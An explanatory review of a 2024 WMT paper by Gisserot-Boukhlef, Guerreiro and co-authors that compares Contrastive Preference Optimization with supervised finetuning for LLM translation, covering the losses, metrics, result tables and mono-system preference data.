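# Nuno M. Guerreiro and co-authors on whether preference alignment is the best way to improve LLM translation

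## The question, the two training methods and the design of the study

Developers who turn a large language model into a translator usually finish by training it on good translations. Preference alignment is another way to do this last step. The model trains on pairs of translations of the same sentence and learns to favour the better one in each pair. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues (2024), in *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?*, compared this with supervised finetuning (SFT), which uses only the better translation.

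Guerreiro and co-authors found that preference alignment is not always the best way to improve LLM translation. The preference method they studied, Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO), usually beat supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the automatic metric used to judge which translations were better. But its results varied widely with the choice of that metric and the systems that supplied the translations, and scores on other metrics sometimes fell.

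Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues released the paper in September 2024 and published it that November at WMT, the main annual conference on machine translation. Hippolyte Gisserot-Boukhlef, of the Artefact Research Center and CentraleSupélec in France, is the first of six authors. Nuno M. Guerreiro, of the Lisbon translation company Unbabel and several research institutes, is the last. Guerreiro and the second author, Ricardo Rei, were also joint first authors of the papers presenting both neural metrics in the study. The study therefore partly tests the effects of training models towards metrics that two of its authors helped develop, which makes the unflattering results a little more persuasive.

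### Lexical and neural metrics

Human raters set the standard in translation, but they cost too much to score every output. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) still describe human evaluation as reliable but expensive, and automatic metrics as cheap but often biased.

A lexical metric measures how closely the wording of a translation matches a human reference translation included in the dataset. BLEU counts shared word sequences, while chrF, the main lexical metric in this study, counts shared character sequences. Both are easy to interpret, but a good translation scores lower on them if it uses different words from the reference.

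A neural metric is a trained model that predicts the rating a person would give a translation. Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023) built one, *xCOMET*, by training a large multilingual text encoder on about a million direct assessments, in which annotators score a translation from 0 to 100, and then on 176,000 samples in which errors are labelled by severity. The metric gives a sentence an overall score and also marks the errors it detects as minor, major or critical. A second score, which feeds into the overall one, is calculated from those marks by starting at 25 points and subtracting 1 for each minor error, 5 for each major error and 10 for each critical error. A sentence with two minor errors and one major error loses 7 points and scores 18/25, or 0.72.

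The largest xCOMET has 10.7 billion parameters and can score a translation against the source sentence, the human reference or both. The 2024 study uses the source-only mode, which it calls xCOMET-QE. QE stands for quality estimation, which means scoring without a reference. The study's other neural metric, CometKiwi, never uses a reference. Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) presented the version used in the study in *Scaling up COMETKIWI*, and their systems came first in that year's WMT quality estimation tasks. xCOMET has the same architecture as this version of CometKiwi, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated metrics.

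On news translations from WMT 2022, the largest xCOMET model, when given reference translations, reached an average correlation of 0.61 with expert ratings of single sentences. COMET-22, an older neural metric, reached 0.51. This is a real improvement, but it still leaves a lot of room for a translation to score well without being good. Neural metrics also don't always beat lexical ones. On a deliberately harder test set, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, found that the lexical metric chrF was among the best at scoring individual segments, ahead of trained metrics that had recently done well. They called the result surprising and did not have a full explanation for it.

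### From picking outputs to training on scores

Researchers first used neural metrics to improve translation at decoding time, when the model produces its output. The model samples many candidate translations, a metric scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. This is called N-best reranking when the metric doesn't need a reference translation. Minimum Bayes risk decoding uses a reference-based metric and, without a human reference, compares each candidate with the others. Both methods tend to beat the usual search for the most probable translation, but they require generating and scoring many candidates for every sentence.

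Finetuning moves that computation into a single round of training. Developers can filter their training data with a metric and keep the best translations, or train a model to imitate the output of minimum Bayes risk decoding. They can also use the metric to label pairs of translations and train on the preferences. This training uses only which translation in each pair scored higher, not the scores themselves. The metric is therefore only an indirect target, so researchers need to check whether the model improves on it.

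Automatic evaluation may also overstate the quality of translations from any method of this kind. Kocmi and colleagues (2025) warned that their preliminary automatic ranking of the WMT25 systems might favour those that rerank their outputs by quality estimation or use minimum Bayes risk decoding. A system that selects outputs by a metric will tend to score well on that metric and similar ones, and a model trained on the metric's choices may get the same unearned advantage.

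### The SFT, DPO and CPO losses

Write $x$ for the source sentence, $y^c$ for the chosen (better) translation and $y^r$ for the rejected (worse) one. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to a translation. For a single example, the SFT loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y^c \mid x).$$

Lowering it means raising the probability of the chosen translation. The rejected translation doesn't appear.

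CPO descends from a method for training general-purpose language models on human preferences, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO). The standard recipe at the time was to fit a reward model to human choices and then use reinforcement learning to raise the reward, with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. A constant $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the best possible model under this objective has a closed form. One can turn the formula around and write the reward as $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the trained model's probability and the starting model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison of two answers to the same prompt that last term cancels, and what remains is a loss that needs no separate reward model:

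$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^r \mid x)}\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The DPO literature calls this copy the reference model, which is unrelated to the human reference.

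The frozen copy is expensive. The trainer has to hold two models in memory and run both on every example, which by the count of Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, doubles both the memory and the processing time. Their fix was to replace $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with a uniform model, one that gives every translation the same probability, so that the two $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ terms cancel. They justify this with a proof that the simplified loss is an upper bound, up to a constant, on a version of the DPO loss. In that version $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is an ideal model that matches the distribution of chosen translations exactly, and not the starting model that DPO normally uses. To stop the trained model from wandering away from the chosen translations, they then added the SFT loss back in:

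$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = \underbrace{-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^c \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y^r \mid x)}\right)}_{\text{preference term}} \; \underbrace{-\log \pi_\theta(y^c \mid x)}_{\text{SFT term}}.$$

Both Xu and colleagues and the 2024 study set $\beta = 0.1$, following the DPO paper.

To see what each term does, suppose the model starts with a log-probability of −20 for the chosen translation and −18 for the rejected one, so the rejected one is more likely.

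| Situation | Chosen | Rejected | Preference term | SFT term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −20 | −18 | 0.80 | 20 |
| Rejected translation falls by 20 | −20 | −38 | 0.15 | 20 |
| Both then fall by 5 | −25 | −43 | 0.15 | 25 |

At the start the gap is −2, which $\beta$ shrinks to −0.2, so the preference term, $-\log \sigma(-0.2)$, is about 0.80. Training can cut this to about 0.15 by making the rejected translation so unlikely that the gap rises to 18, without making the chosen translation any more likely. If the log-probabilities of both translations then fall by 5, the gap and the preference term stay the same, and only the SFT term changes, rising from 20 to 25. The DPO loss has the same weakness because it also depends only on a difference, to which the frozen model adds a constant.

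The preference term also has less effect as the model learns to favour the chosen translation. Its gradient is weighted by the logistic function of $\beta$ times the difference between the rejected and chosen log-probabilities (rejected minus chosen). In the example, this weight falls from about 0.55 at the start to 0.14 once the chosen log-probability is 18 higher, so pairs that the model still ranks wrongly have more influence.

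In practice the SFT term seems to matter a lot. When Xu and colleagues retrained their model with each term alone, its translations scored worse on their metrics than with both. They also found that adding the SFT term to the ordinary DPO loss improved the results substantially.

### Why Xu and colleagues proposed CPO

Xu and colleagues had two complaints about SFT. The first is that training on human references caps a model at the quality of those references, which can be worse than what good models already produce. They scored the human translations in FLORES-200, a multilingual dataset with a reputation for quality, against the output of GPT-4 and ALMA-13B-LoRA, a 13-billion-parameter translation model built on Meta's Llama 2. For translations into English, the references averaged 88.82 on xCOMET, compared with 92.68 for ALMA and 94.66 for GPT-4. In one Chinese example, the human translator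 wrote only "CEP" where both systems spelled out the name of Haiti's electoral council.

The evidence that references can be worse than model output is much weaker for translation out of English. The references averaged 94.42, slightly above both systems, although ALMA's output still scored higher than the reference on about 35% of sentences. All of these comparisons rest on neural metrics, so they show that references can score lower than model output, which doesn't necessarily mean they are worse translations.

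The second complaint is that SFT never teaches a model what to avoid. Even if it is finetuned on the best available translation, the model gets no signal about translations that are nearly right but drop a phrase or get a detail wrong. CPO provides that signal by using a good but flawed translation as the rejected example. Xu and colleagues tested whether the quality of the rejected translation matters by replacing it with text they had damaged by deleting and reordering words. The out-of-English xCOMET score after CPO dropped from 94.05 to 92.80, so most of the benefit disappeared. This fits their idea that the model has to learn from realistic mistakes.

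Their main result was for translation out of English, on WMT test sets from 2021 and 2022. CPO raised ALMA-13B-LoRA's xCOMET score from 92.76 to 94.05, above GPT-4's 93.23. SFT on the same chosen translations slightly lowered the score, to 92.54, as did DPO, to 92.25. The GPT-4 version dates from November 2023, so the comparison is now mostly of historical interest, but at the time it was striking for a 13B model after training on about 22,000 examples.

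In the same experiments, however, out-of-English BLEU fell from 31.87 to 27.03. Xu and colleagues argued that BLEU had become a poor measure of strong translation models. They also considered whether CPO had only taught the model to score well on the metrics, without translating better. They collected some human ratings, and they also pointed out that SFT and DPO had failed to raise the scores with the same data. From that failure they inferred that CPO's gains were unlikely to come from metric bias alone. This inference looks weak, because a method that optimises harder could exploit a flaw in the metric that gentler methods do not.

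### Data, training and tests

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues kept close to this setup so that they could vary one thing at a time. Every run starts from the same base model, ALMA-13B-LoRA, and trains on the FLORES-200 sentences that Xu and colleagues used. These provide over 20,000 translation pairs in ten directions, into and out of English, for Czech, German, Icelandic, Russian and Chinese. The base model's developers had already trained it on part of FLORES-200.

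In the main experiments, each source sentence has three candidate translations: one from the base model, one from GPT-4 and the human reference. A reward metric scores all three. The highest scorer becomes the chosen translation, the lowest becomes the rejected one, and the middle one is not used. Xu and colleagues had averaged two neural metrics for this step. The 2024 study uses one metric at a time, either xCOMET-QE, CometKiwi or chrF, to show how optimizing for one affects scores on the others. With chrF, the human reference is always the chosen translation, because chrF measures overlap with that reference. In further experiments, the authors removed candidate systems, fixed which system supplied the chosen translation, or sampled all candidates from the base model.

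On the training sentences, GPT-4 averaged 94.58 on xCOMET-QE, the base model 93.09 and the human references 91.84. Choosing sentence by sentence widens the spread considerably, with the chosen translations averaging 97.24 and the rejected ones 87.86. No system is best on every sentence, and the human reference can be either the chosen or the rejected translation in a pair.

Guerreiro and his co-authors then trained one model with CPO and another with SFT on the chosen translations from the same data. Since the CPO loss is the SFT loss plus the preference term, this comparison isolates what the rejected translation adds. They used the training settings of Xu and colleagues. Both models were trained with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which updates only a small set of added weights, here with rank 16 and about 12 million parameters, or 0.1% of the model. Training makes one pass through the data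 in batches of 128, or roughly 160 updates, with a learning rate that starts at $10^{-4}$ and decays.

At test time the models use greedy decoding, taking the most probable next token at each step, so metrics play no part in selecting the output. The main test set, WMT'22, has 17,471 sentence pairs in the same ten directions. The authors repeated the comparisons on WMT'23, which covers seven of those directions. They report xCOMET-QE, CometKiwi and chrF throughout, use BLEU and Google's neural metric MetricX as additional checks, and test differences between methods with one-tailed paired t-tests at the 5% level. They collected no human ratings of the outputs, which they list as a limitation.

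## Contrastive Preference Optimization against supervised finetuning with three candidate systems

In their main comparison, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues took candidates from the base model, GPT-4 and the human reference, and trained an SFT model and a CPO model for each reward metric. These are the scores on WMT'22, and higher is better in every column.

| Reward metric | Training | xCOMET-QE, into English | xCOMET-QE, out of English | CometKiwi, into English | CometKiwi, out of English | chrF, into English | chrF, out of English |
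|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | base model | 87.80 | 91.91 | 80.86 | 81.17 | 58.53 | 49.49 |
| xCOMET-QE | SFT | 89.13 | 92.38 | 81.49 | 81.67 | 59.82 | 50.28 |
| xCOMET-QE | CPO | 89.95 | 92.75 | 81.89 | 83.60 | 59.83 | 47.69 |
| CometKiwi | SFT | 89.26 | 92.44 | 81.70 | 81.93 | 60.01 | 50.49 |
| CometKiwi | CPO | 89.82 | 92.19 | 82.04 | 83.64 | 60.22 | 48.11 |
| chrF | SFT | 87.61 | 92.20 | 80.82 | 81.70 | 56.97 | 50.30 |
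| chrF | CPO | 78.51 | 88.89 | 75.62 | 80.99 | 45.32 | 42.50 |

### Results with neural reward metrics

With preference pairs chosen using xCOMET-QE, CPO beat SFT on that metric by 0.82 points when translating into English and 0.37 points when translating out of English. Into English, chrF also rose, by practically the same amount with both methods. Out of English, CPO raised CometKiwi by 2.43 points over the base model, about five times as much as SFT did, but it lowered chrF from 49.49 to 47.69, while SFT raised it to 50.28.

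The additional metrics show the same split between metrics that count shared wording and metrics trained to predict human ratings. Out-of-English BLEU fell from 28.28 to 25.63 with CPO and rose to 28.91 with SFT. On MetricX, where lower is better, the base model scored 1.83, SFT 1.77 and CPO 1.64. The study used the version of MetricX that compares a translation with the human reference, as chrF and BLEU do, so access to the reference doesn't explain the disagreement.

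Xu and colleagues cite estimates from Kocmi and colleagues of how often people agree with a metric about which of two systems is better. A gap of 1.24 points on xCOMET corresponds to 80% agreement, 0.76 to 70% and 0.37 to 60%, where 50% is chance. CPO's out-of-English lead over SFT on xCOMET-QE therefore corresponds to 60% agreement, and its 1.93-point lead on CometKiwi to between 85% and 90%. Both figures probably overstate CPO's advantage, because it was trained towards one of these metrics and the two are related.

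The results also vary by language in ways the averages don't show. Into English, CPO beat SFT on xCOMET-QE for all five languages. Out of English, most of its lead came from Russian (94.52 against 93.18) and German (97.34 against 96.57). For Czech it scored 90.86, below SFT's 91.49 and about the same as the base model. Its chrF fell below the base model's in all five out-of-English directions, so the loss of overlap was more consistent than the gain on the neural metric.

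With CometKiwi as the reward metric, CPO again won on the reward metric and again lost chrF out of English. But it now scored slightly below SFT on xCOMET-QE, at 92.19 against 92.44. This is a little surprising, because the two metrics are similar and the authors expect them to correlate. Xu and colleagues saw no such effect when they tried the same swap. Their CPO model scored 93.97 on out-of-English xCOMET with pairs chosen using CometKiwi alone and 94.09 with pairs chosen using xCOMET, both well above SFT.

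### Results with chrF as the reward metric

With chrF as the reward metric, the human reference is always the chosen translation if it is among the candidates, since it overlaps perfectly with itself. The rejected translation is whichever of the other two overlaps less with the reference. SFT on this data is therefore ordinary finetuning on human references, some of which the base model had already trained on. It changed little, with into-English chrF falling from 58.53 to 56.97 and out-of-English chrF rising to 50.30.

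CPO on the same data made translations much worse. Into English, chrF, the metric CPO was supposed to improve, fell from 58.53 to 45.32, and xCOMET-QE fell from 87.80 to 78.51. Out of English, chrF fell by 7 points and xCOMET-QE by 3, while CometKiwi barely changed.

This doesn't show that chrF is a bad reward metric, because switching to chrF also changes which system supplies the chosen translations. To separate the effect of the metric from that of the system, Guerreiro and co-authors removed the human reference from the candidates. They still used chrF to measure overlap with the reference, but the chosen translation could now come only from GPT-4 or the base model. CPO then raised chrF to 60.63 into English and 51.11 out of English, the highest scores of any model in the three-system experiments. The neural metrics also rose for translation into English, but out of English they fell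 below the base model's scores, to 90.83 on xCOMET-QE and 79.37 on CometKiwi. So CPO does improve chrF as intended once the references are removed, but the out-of-English trade-off reverses, with overlap improving while the neural scores fall. SFT on the same data had a much milder trade-off out of English (91.99 on xCOMET-QE, 80.96 on CometKiwi and 50.57 on chrF).

*Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026), a later study of translation with and without document context, also found a lexical metric to be a worse choice. Picking preference pairs by BLEU led to noticeably lower scores than picking them by COMET, the family of neural metrics that includes xCOMET. Whether COMET scored sentences or whole documents made almost no difference. However, the study's main scores are also COMET scores, which gives the pairs picked by COMET an advantage.

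### Removing one candidate system

Guerreiro and co-authors then returned to xCOMET-QE as the reward metric and removed each candidate system in turn. This left two systems, whose translations formed each training pair, with the one xCOMET-QE scored higher as the preferred translation. The two methods responded differently in the out-of-English results.

| Candidate systems | SFT: xCOMET-QE | CometKiwi | chrF | CPO: xCOMET-QE | CometKiwi | chrF |
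|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all three | 92.38 | 81.67 | 50.28 | 92.75 | 83.60 | 47.69 |
| without human reference | 92.22 | 81.33 | 50.05 | 92.44 | 81.97 | 50.67 |
| without base model | 92.32 | 81.65 | 50.52 | 92.74 | 83.13 | 48.54 |
| without GPT-4 | 92.33 | 81.74 | 50.06 | 92.22 | 83.16 | 46.82 |

Without human references, CPO's chrF recovers to 50.67, above the base model's. The authors conclude that the references may have caused the drop in chrF. But CometKiwi falls from 83.60 to 81.97, leaving only 0.80 of the 2.43 points CPO had gained over the base model, and more than a third of the gain on xCOMET-QE also disappears. The pairs containing references seem to have produced both the drop in chrF and much of the improvement on the neural metrics. This experiment can't establish whether the lost part of that improvement was real.

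The remaining difference is smaller but much more consistent. When both are trained on the same pairs without references, CPO beats SFT on all three main metrics in both groups of directions. Into English, CPO scores 89.91 against 89.32 on xCOMET-QE, 81.86 against 81.58 on CometKiwi and 60.59 against 60.08 on chrF. Only BLEU is lower with CPO, by 0.36 points into English and 0.22 out of English. This is arguably the best result for CPO in the three-system experiments, though Guerreiro and co-authors give it little emphasis.

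Removing GPT-4 lowers CPO's xCOMET-QE score the most, from 89.95 to 88.81 into English and from 92.75 to 92.22 out of English. Guerreiro and co-authors expected this because GPT-4 had the highest average quality of the three systems. Removing the base model makes little difference, whereas Xu and colleagues found that it clearly hurt CPO out of English. In both studies, GPT-4's translations matter for translation into English. Xu and colleagues did not report results without the references.

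Across the four sets of candidates, SFT's out-of-English chrF varies by about half a point (50.05 to 50.52), while CPO's varies by almost four points (46.82 to 50.67). Guerreiro and co-authors describe CPO's dependence on the choice of candidate systems as sensitivity or a lack of robustness. They use "instability" to mean that different metrics disagree about the same model. They do not report variation between repeated training runs with the same data.

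### Always choosing the same system

In the last of these experiments, the authors built three datasets. The chosen translation always came from the base model in the first, from the human reference in the second and from GPT-4 in the third. The rejected translation came from one of the other two systems and had to score lower than the chosen one on xCOMET-QE. If neither scored lower, the authors discarded the sentence. The chosen translation did not have to score highest of the three.

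CPO did worse than SFT on all three metrics, both into and out of English, no matter which system supplied the chosen translations. When the base model supplied them, the differences were small. On xCOMET-QE, CPO scored 87.94 into English and 91.75 out of English, against 88.17 and 91.94 for SFT. SFT is a weak baseline in this case because it only trains the base model on its own output. When GPT-4, the strongest candidate system, supplied the chosen translations, the two methods were close into English, but out of English CPO fell to 90.50, below both SFT (91.96) and the base model.

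The worst results came when the human reference was always the chosen translation. CPO's xCOMET-QE scores fell to 81.95 into English and 86.97 out of English, while SFT's held at 88.04 and 92.35. In their conference talk, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues called CPO "highly non robust to the preference setting" and said SFT was significantly more stable in this setting.

The damage was very uneven across languages, as the scores for each direction show.

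| Direction | Base xCOMET-QE | SFT xCOMET-QE | CPO xCOMET-QE | Base chrF | CPO chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to English | 83.42 | 83.78 | 71.82 | 65.81 | 54.77 |
| Icelandic to English | 76.22 | 76.86 | 62.78 | 59.72 | 51.44 |
| German to English | 93.33 | 93.35 | 89.61 | 55.24 | 47.32 |
| Russian to English | 89.68 | 89.39 | 83.04 | 62.72 | 51.27 |
| Chinese to English | 89.49 | 90.21 | 90.71 | 51.25 | 41.49 |
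| English to Czech | 90.80 | 91.36 | 79.03 | 53.58 | 40.19 |
| English to Icelandic | 89.15 | 89.44 | 76.02 | 53.31 | 43.95 |
| English to German | 96.32 | 96.67 | 96.57 | 56.95 | 48.62 |
| English to Russian | 92.77 | 93.29 | 93.39 | 51.93 | 42.24 |
| English to Chinese | 89.10 | 89.52 | 84.25 | 33.62 | 26.14 |

On xCOMET-QE, Czech and Icelandic lost between 11 and 14 points in each direction, while English to German and English to Russian rose slightly and Chinese to English rose by 1.22 points. chrF fell by at least 7 points in every direction, even the three where xCOMET-QE rose. The CPO models trained with chrF as the reward metric also had references as the chosen translations, and they show much the same pattern. Czech and Icelandic dropped steeply in both directions, while English to German and English to Russian again gained a little on xCOMET-QE. These models were trained separately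 on somewhat different data, so the unevenness is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

The neural metrics also conflict on the extent of this damage. For Chinese to English, CometKiwi fell from 74.32 to 70.87 while xCOMET-QE rose. Averaged over the out-of-English directions, MetricX improved slightly, from 1.83 to 1.79, even though the same model lost almost 5 points on xCOMET-QE and more than 10 on BLEU. None of these scores alone is a reliable measure of how much quality was lost.

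### The same models on WMT'23

The main pattern holds on WMT'23, which has no Icelandic. With xCOMET-QE as the reward metric, CPO scored 89.77 into English and 88.09 out of English on that metric, against 88.96 and 87.07 for SFT. CPO's lead out of English was larger than on WMT'22, and so was its loss of chrF. It lowered chrF from the base model's 47.31 to 44.29, while SFT raised it to 48.38. Removing the references again restored chrF, to 48.88, and lowered CometKiwi, from 76.75 to 74.46. With references removed for both, CPO again beat SFT on all three metrics in both groups.

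The large failures also reappeared. With chrF as the reward metric and references among the candidates, CPO's into-English chrF fell from 52.30 to 41.46. When the reference was always the chosen translation, CPO scored 84.06 on xCOMET-QE into English and 81.01 out of English, while SFT scored 88.33 and 87.29.

Some smaller findings did not carry over. With CometKiwi as the reward metric, CPO now scored slightly higher than SFT on out-of-English xCOMET-QE, where it had previously scored lower. When the base model's translation was always the chosen one, CPO matched SFT or scored slightly higher on the neural metrics. Removing references lowered CPO's out-of-English xCOMET-QE score about as much as removing GPT-4 did. Differences of a few tenths of a point on WMT'22 probably shouldn't be given much weight.

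### The disagreement with Xu and colleagues over SFT

In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, SFT slightly lowered the xCOMET score for translation out of English, from 92.76 to 92.54. In the later study, it raised the score from 91.91 to 92.38, although the base model was the same. Both groups found that SFT improved translation into English.

A small part of the difference comes from averaging. The later study weights every test sentence equally, whereas Xu and colleagues weight every language equally. With languages weighted equally, the later study's scores are 91.63 for the base model and 92.05 after SFT. The two studies' SFT models are then about 0.5 points apart, but their base models, which should be identical, are 1.1 points apart, so most of the disagreement is in the base model's score.

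The reward metrics differed, but this is unlikely to explain it. Xu and colleagues chose preference pairs by their average xCOMET and CometKiwi score, and added some human-labelled pairs for English to German and English to Chinese. When they retrained their CPO model with xCOMET alone, its score moved from 94.05 to 94.09, and without the human-labelled pairs it was 93.95. They ran these checks only for CPO, but the effects are tiny, and the choice of training data can't change a model's score before training.

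The test sets don't seem to explain the gap either. Xu and colleagues took Icelandic from WMT'21 and the other languages from WMT'22, while the later study labels its whole test set WMT'22. But the base model's scores also differ for Czech (92.38 against 90.80), which both groups took from WMT'22. Neither paper explains the gap, but decoding is one possible cause. The later study used greedy decoding, and if Xu and colleagues searched more widely for a probable translation, their base model would have scored higher to begin with, leaving SFT less to improve.

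The gap also affects CPO's apparent advantage over SFT. For translation out of English, CPO's xCOMET lead was 1.51 points in the original paper, about four times the 0.37 points in the later one.

### Limits of the comparison and results with other base models

The significance tests compare two finished models over the test sentences. With more than 17,000 sentences, even a small average difference can be significant, and this doesn't show that CPO would win again if both models were retrained with a different random seed. In the experiments that fix the chosen system, the number of discarded sentences depends on which system is chosen. Training makes a single pass through the data, so a smaller dataset also means fewer updates. This doesn't affect the comparison between SFT and CPO within each dataset, because both train on the same sentences, but differences between reference-chosen and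 GPT-4-chosen models may partly reflect the amount of training.

All of the models also start from the same base model. *Modeling User Preferences with Automatic Metrics* (Agrawal, de Souza and colleagues, 2024), which Guerreiro co-authored, gives some evidence about other base models. The researchers trained two sizes of TowerInstruct, a family of translation models, on 18,000 preference pairs. The candidates for each sentence came from up to six translation systems, with no human references, and the researchers chose the pairs by averaging the scores of two xCOMET models. These are the out-of-English results on WMT'23.

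| Model | Training | xCOMET | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| TowerInstruct-7B | none | 85.32 | 52.25 |
| TowerInstruct-7B | SFT | 85.11 | 53.29 |
| TowerInstruct-7B | CPO | 86.43 | 52.95 |
| TowerInstruct-13B | none | 86.55 | 54.15 |
| TowerInstruct-13B | SFT | 86.12 | 54.87 |
| TowerInstruct-13B | CPO | 87.22 | 54.45 |

CPO raised xCOMET without lowering chrF, which fits the result for ALMA without references. SFT slightly lowered xCOMET at both sizes, which is closer to what Xu and colleagues found. But chrF can still fall when the references are left out. When Agrawal and colleagues trained the 7B model with DPO alone, chrF fell to 49.90, and adding the SFT term brought it back to 52.42.

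CPO did much worse on a low-resource dialect. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Low-Resource Dialect Translation* (2025), which tested the 8-billion-parameter model Aya23-8B on Lebanese Arabic, CPO did worse than SFT in every configuration and often worse than the model before finetuning. The authors suspected that the preference data was to blame, in which the rejected translations came from the model itself.

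## Training on the model's own translations, and why the source of candidates may matter

In their last set of experiments, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues dropped GPT-4 and the human references and took every candidate translation from the base model. Developers can build this mono-system data without access to a stronger model. They can also control the quality of the chosen and rejected translations, which three fixed candidates don't allow.

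### How the pairs are built

1. The base model samples 50 translations of each source sentence. For each token it draws at random from the most probable options that together hold 60% of the probability (top-p 0.6). A temperature of 0.9 tilts the draw slightly towards the likelier ones.
2. xCOMET-QE scores the 50 samples, and the authors rank them from worst to best.
3. The authors also score the greedy translation, which is what the model would normally output, and find where it falls in the ranking.
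4. They count up from that position to pick the chosen translation and down from it to pick the rejected one.

The distances they count, $o^c$ upwards and $o^r$ downwards, are the same for every sentence in a dataset. If $b$ is the rank of the sample just above the greedy translation, the pair is

$$y^c = y^{\min(50,\; b + o^c)}, \qquad y^r = y^{\max(1,\; b - o^r)}.$$

Suppose the greedy translation falls between samples 30 and 31, so that $b = 31$. Distances of 10 and 20 would make sample 41 the chosen translation and sample 11 the rejected one. If a distance goes past the end of the ranking, the method uses the best or worst sample instead.

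For the first dataset, the authors matched the average quality of the multi-system data. The rejected translations average 87.8 on xCOMET-QE and the chosen ones 97.3, compared with 87.9 and 97.2 in the data from three systems. Differences between the resulting models therefore can't come from the pairs' average xCOMET-QE scores.

### Results with the model's own translations

These are the WMT'22 scores with xCOMET-QE as the reward metric. The last row uses a dataset with tuned distances.

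| Training | Candidates | xCOMET-QE, into English | xCOMET-QE, out of English | CometKiwi, into English | CometKiwi, out of English | chrF, into English | chrF, out of English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 87.80 | 91.91 | 80.86 | 81.17 | 58.53 | 49.49 |
| SFT | multi-system | 89.13 | 92.38 | 81.49 | 81.67 | 59.82 | 50.28 |
| SFT | mono-system | 88.51 | 92.17 | 81.29 | 81.54 | 59.05 | 49.41 |
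| CPO | multi-system | 89.95 | 92.75 | 81.89 | 83.60 | 59.83 | 47.69 |
| CPO | mono-system | 89.35 | 92.69 | 81.80 | 82.91 | 59.52 | 49.02 |
| CPO | mono-system, tuned | 89.58 | 92.87 | 81.97 | 83.47 | 59.65 | 49.11 |

CPO again beat SFT on both neural metrics, so its advantage doesn't depend on having a stronger system to learn from. Switching from multi-system to mono-system data lowered CPO's xCOMET-QE score by 0.60 points for translation into English and by almost nothing out of English. But the out-of-English loss of chrF shrank from 1.80 points to 0.47.

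The gains were also more even across languages. With multi-system data, CPO improved xCOMET-QE by only 0.06 points for English to Czech and 0.13 for English to Icelandic. With mono-system data, it improved both by 0.60, but the gains for German and Russian were smaller.

Guerreiro and co-authors conclude that using only the base model's translations almost eliminates the conflict between metrics. This is a fair reading of the WMT'22 results, but the model trained on three-system data without the references scored even better on overlap. Its out-of-English CometKiwi score was almost a point below the mono-system model's, so the choice between the two depends on how far one trusts CometKiwi.

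A small conflict remains on WMT'23. Mono-system CPO lowered out-of-English chrF from 47.31 to 46.65, while SFT on the same data left it at 47.43. Multi-system CPO lowered it much more, by about 3 points.

### How good the chosen and rejected translations should be

The authors then varied the distances by building nine datasets, which combined three quality levels for the chosen translations with three for the rejected ones. The chosen translations averaged 93.60, 95.77 or 98.16 on xCOMET-QE, and the rejected ones averaged 75.36, 84.54 or 92.15. The base model's greedy translations averaged 93.09.

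The tuned dataset in the table uses the best combination, which pairs the highest chosen level (about 105% of the base model's quality) with the middle rejected level (about 90%). Training on this dataset matched or beat multi-system CPO on every out-of-English score except CometKiwi, where it was 0.13 points behind. Results were worse when the chosen translation was barely better than the greedy one, when the rejected one was very bad or nearly as good, and when the gap between the two was very wide.

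The differences are modest. Pairing the best chosen level with the worst rejected level still gave an average of 90.9 over all directions, compared with roughly 91.2 for the best combination and 89.9 for the base model. The authors also compared the nine datasets on WMT'22, which slightly inflates the winner's score there. On WMT'23, tuning made almost no difference for translation into English (89.36 against 89.33). For translation out of English, it added 0.56 points, and the tuned model's 88.50 also beat the 88.09 of multi-system CPO.

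*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) reports a similar pattern for DPO outside translation. Performance rose with the quality of the chosen response, and it was best when the rejected response's reward was about two standard deviations below the average for the model's samples. In practice, using the worst of five random samples as the rejected response was close enough.

### The authors' explanation: one system, similar properties

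Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues suggest that translations from one system tend to have similar properties, so choosing among them with a neural metric is less likely to change the wording. The average chrF of their training pairs supports this.

| Training data | chrF of rejected translations | chrF of chosen translations |
|---|---|---|
| multi-system | 78.48 | 75.95 |
| mono-system, same xCOMET-QE quality | 55.69 | 57.18 |

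In the mono-system pairs, the chosen translation scores slightly higher on both chrF and the neural metrics. In the multi-system pairs, the chosen translation scores higher on the neural metrics, but the rejected one overlaps more with the reference. This is possible because the reference is one of the candidates and has a chrF of 100. Since the other two systems average about 60, the reference must be the chosen translation in roughly 40% of pairs and the rejected one in slightly under half. Most multi-system pairs therefore consist of a human translation and a machine one.

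The evidence suggests that CPO lost chrF because it trained on references as chosen translations, rather than because it learned to reject them. In the scores that Xu and colleagues gave the same training sentences, the references beat the base model only in translation out of English. References should therefore be rejected mostly in translation into English, where chrF did not fall, and chosen more often out of English, where it did. The collapse when the reference was always chosen also points to this explanation. It is still an inference, since the published chrF averages for the pairs don't separate the two groups of directions.

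### Over-rejection and an adaptive penalty

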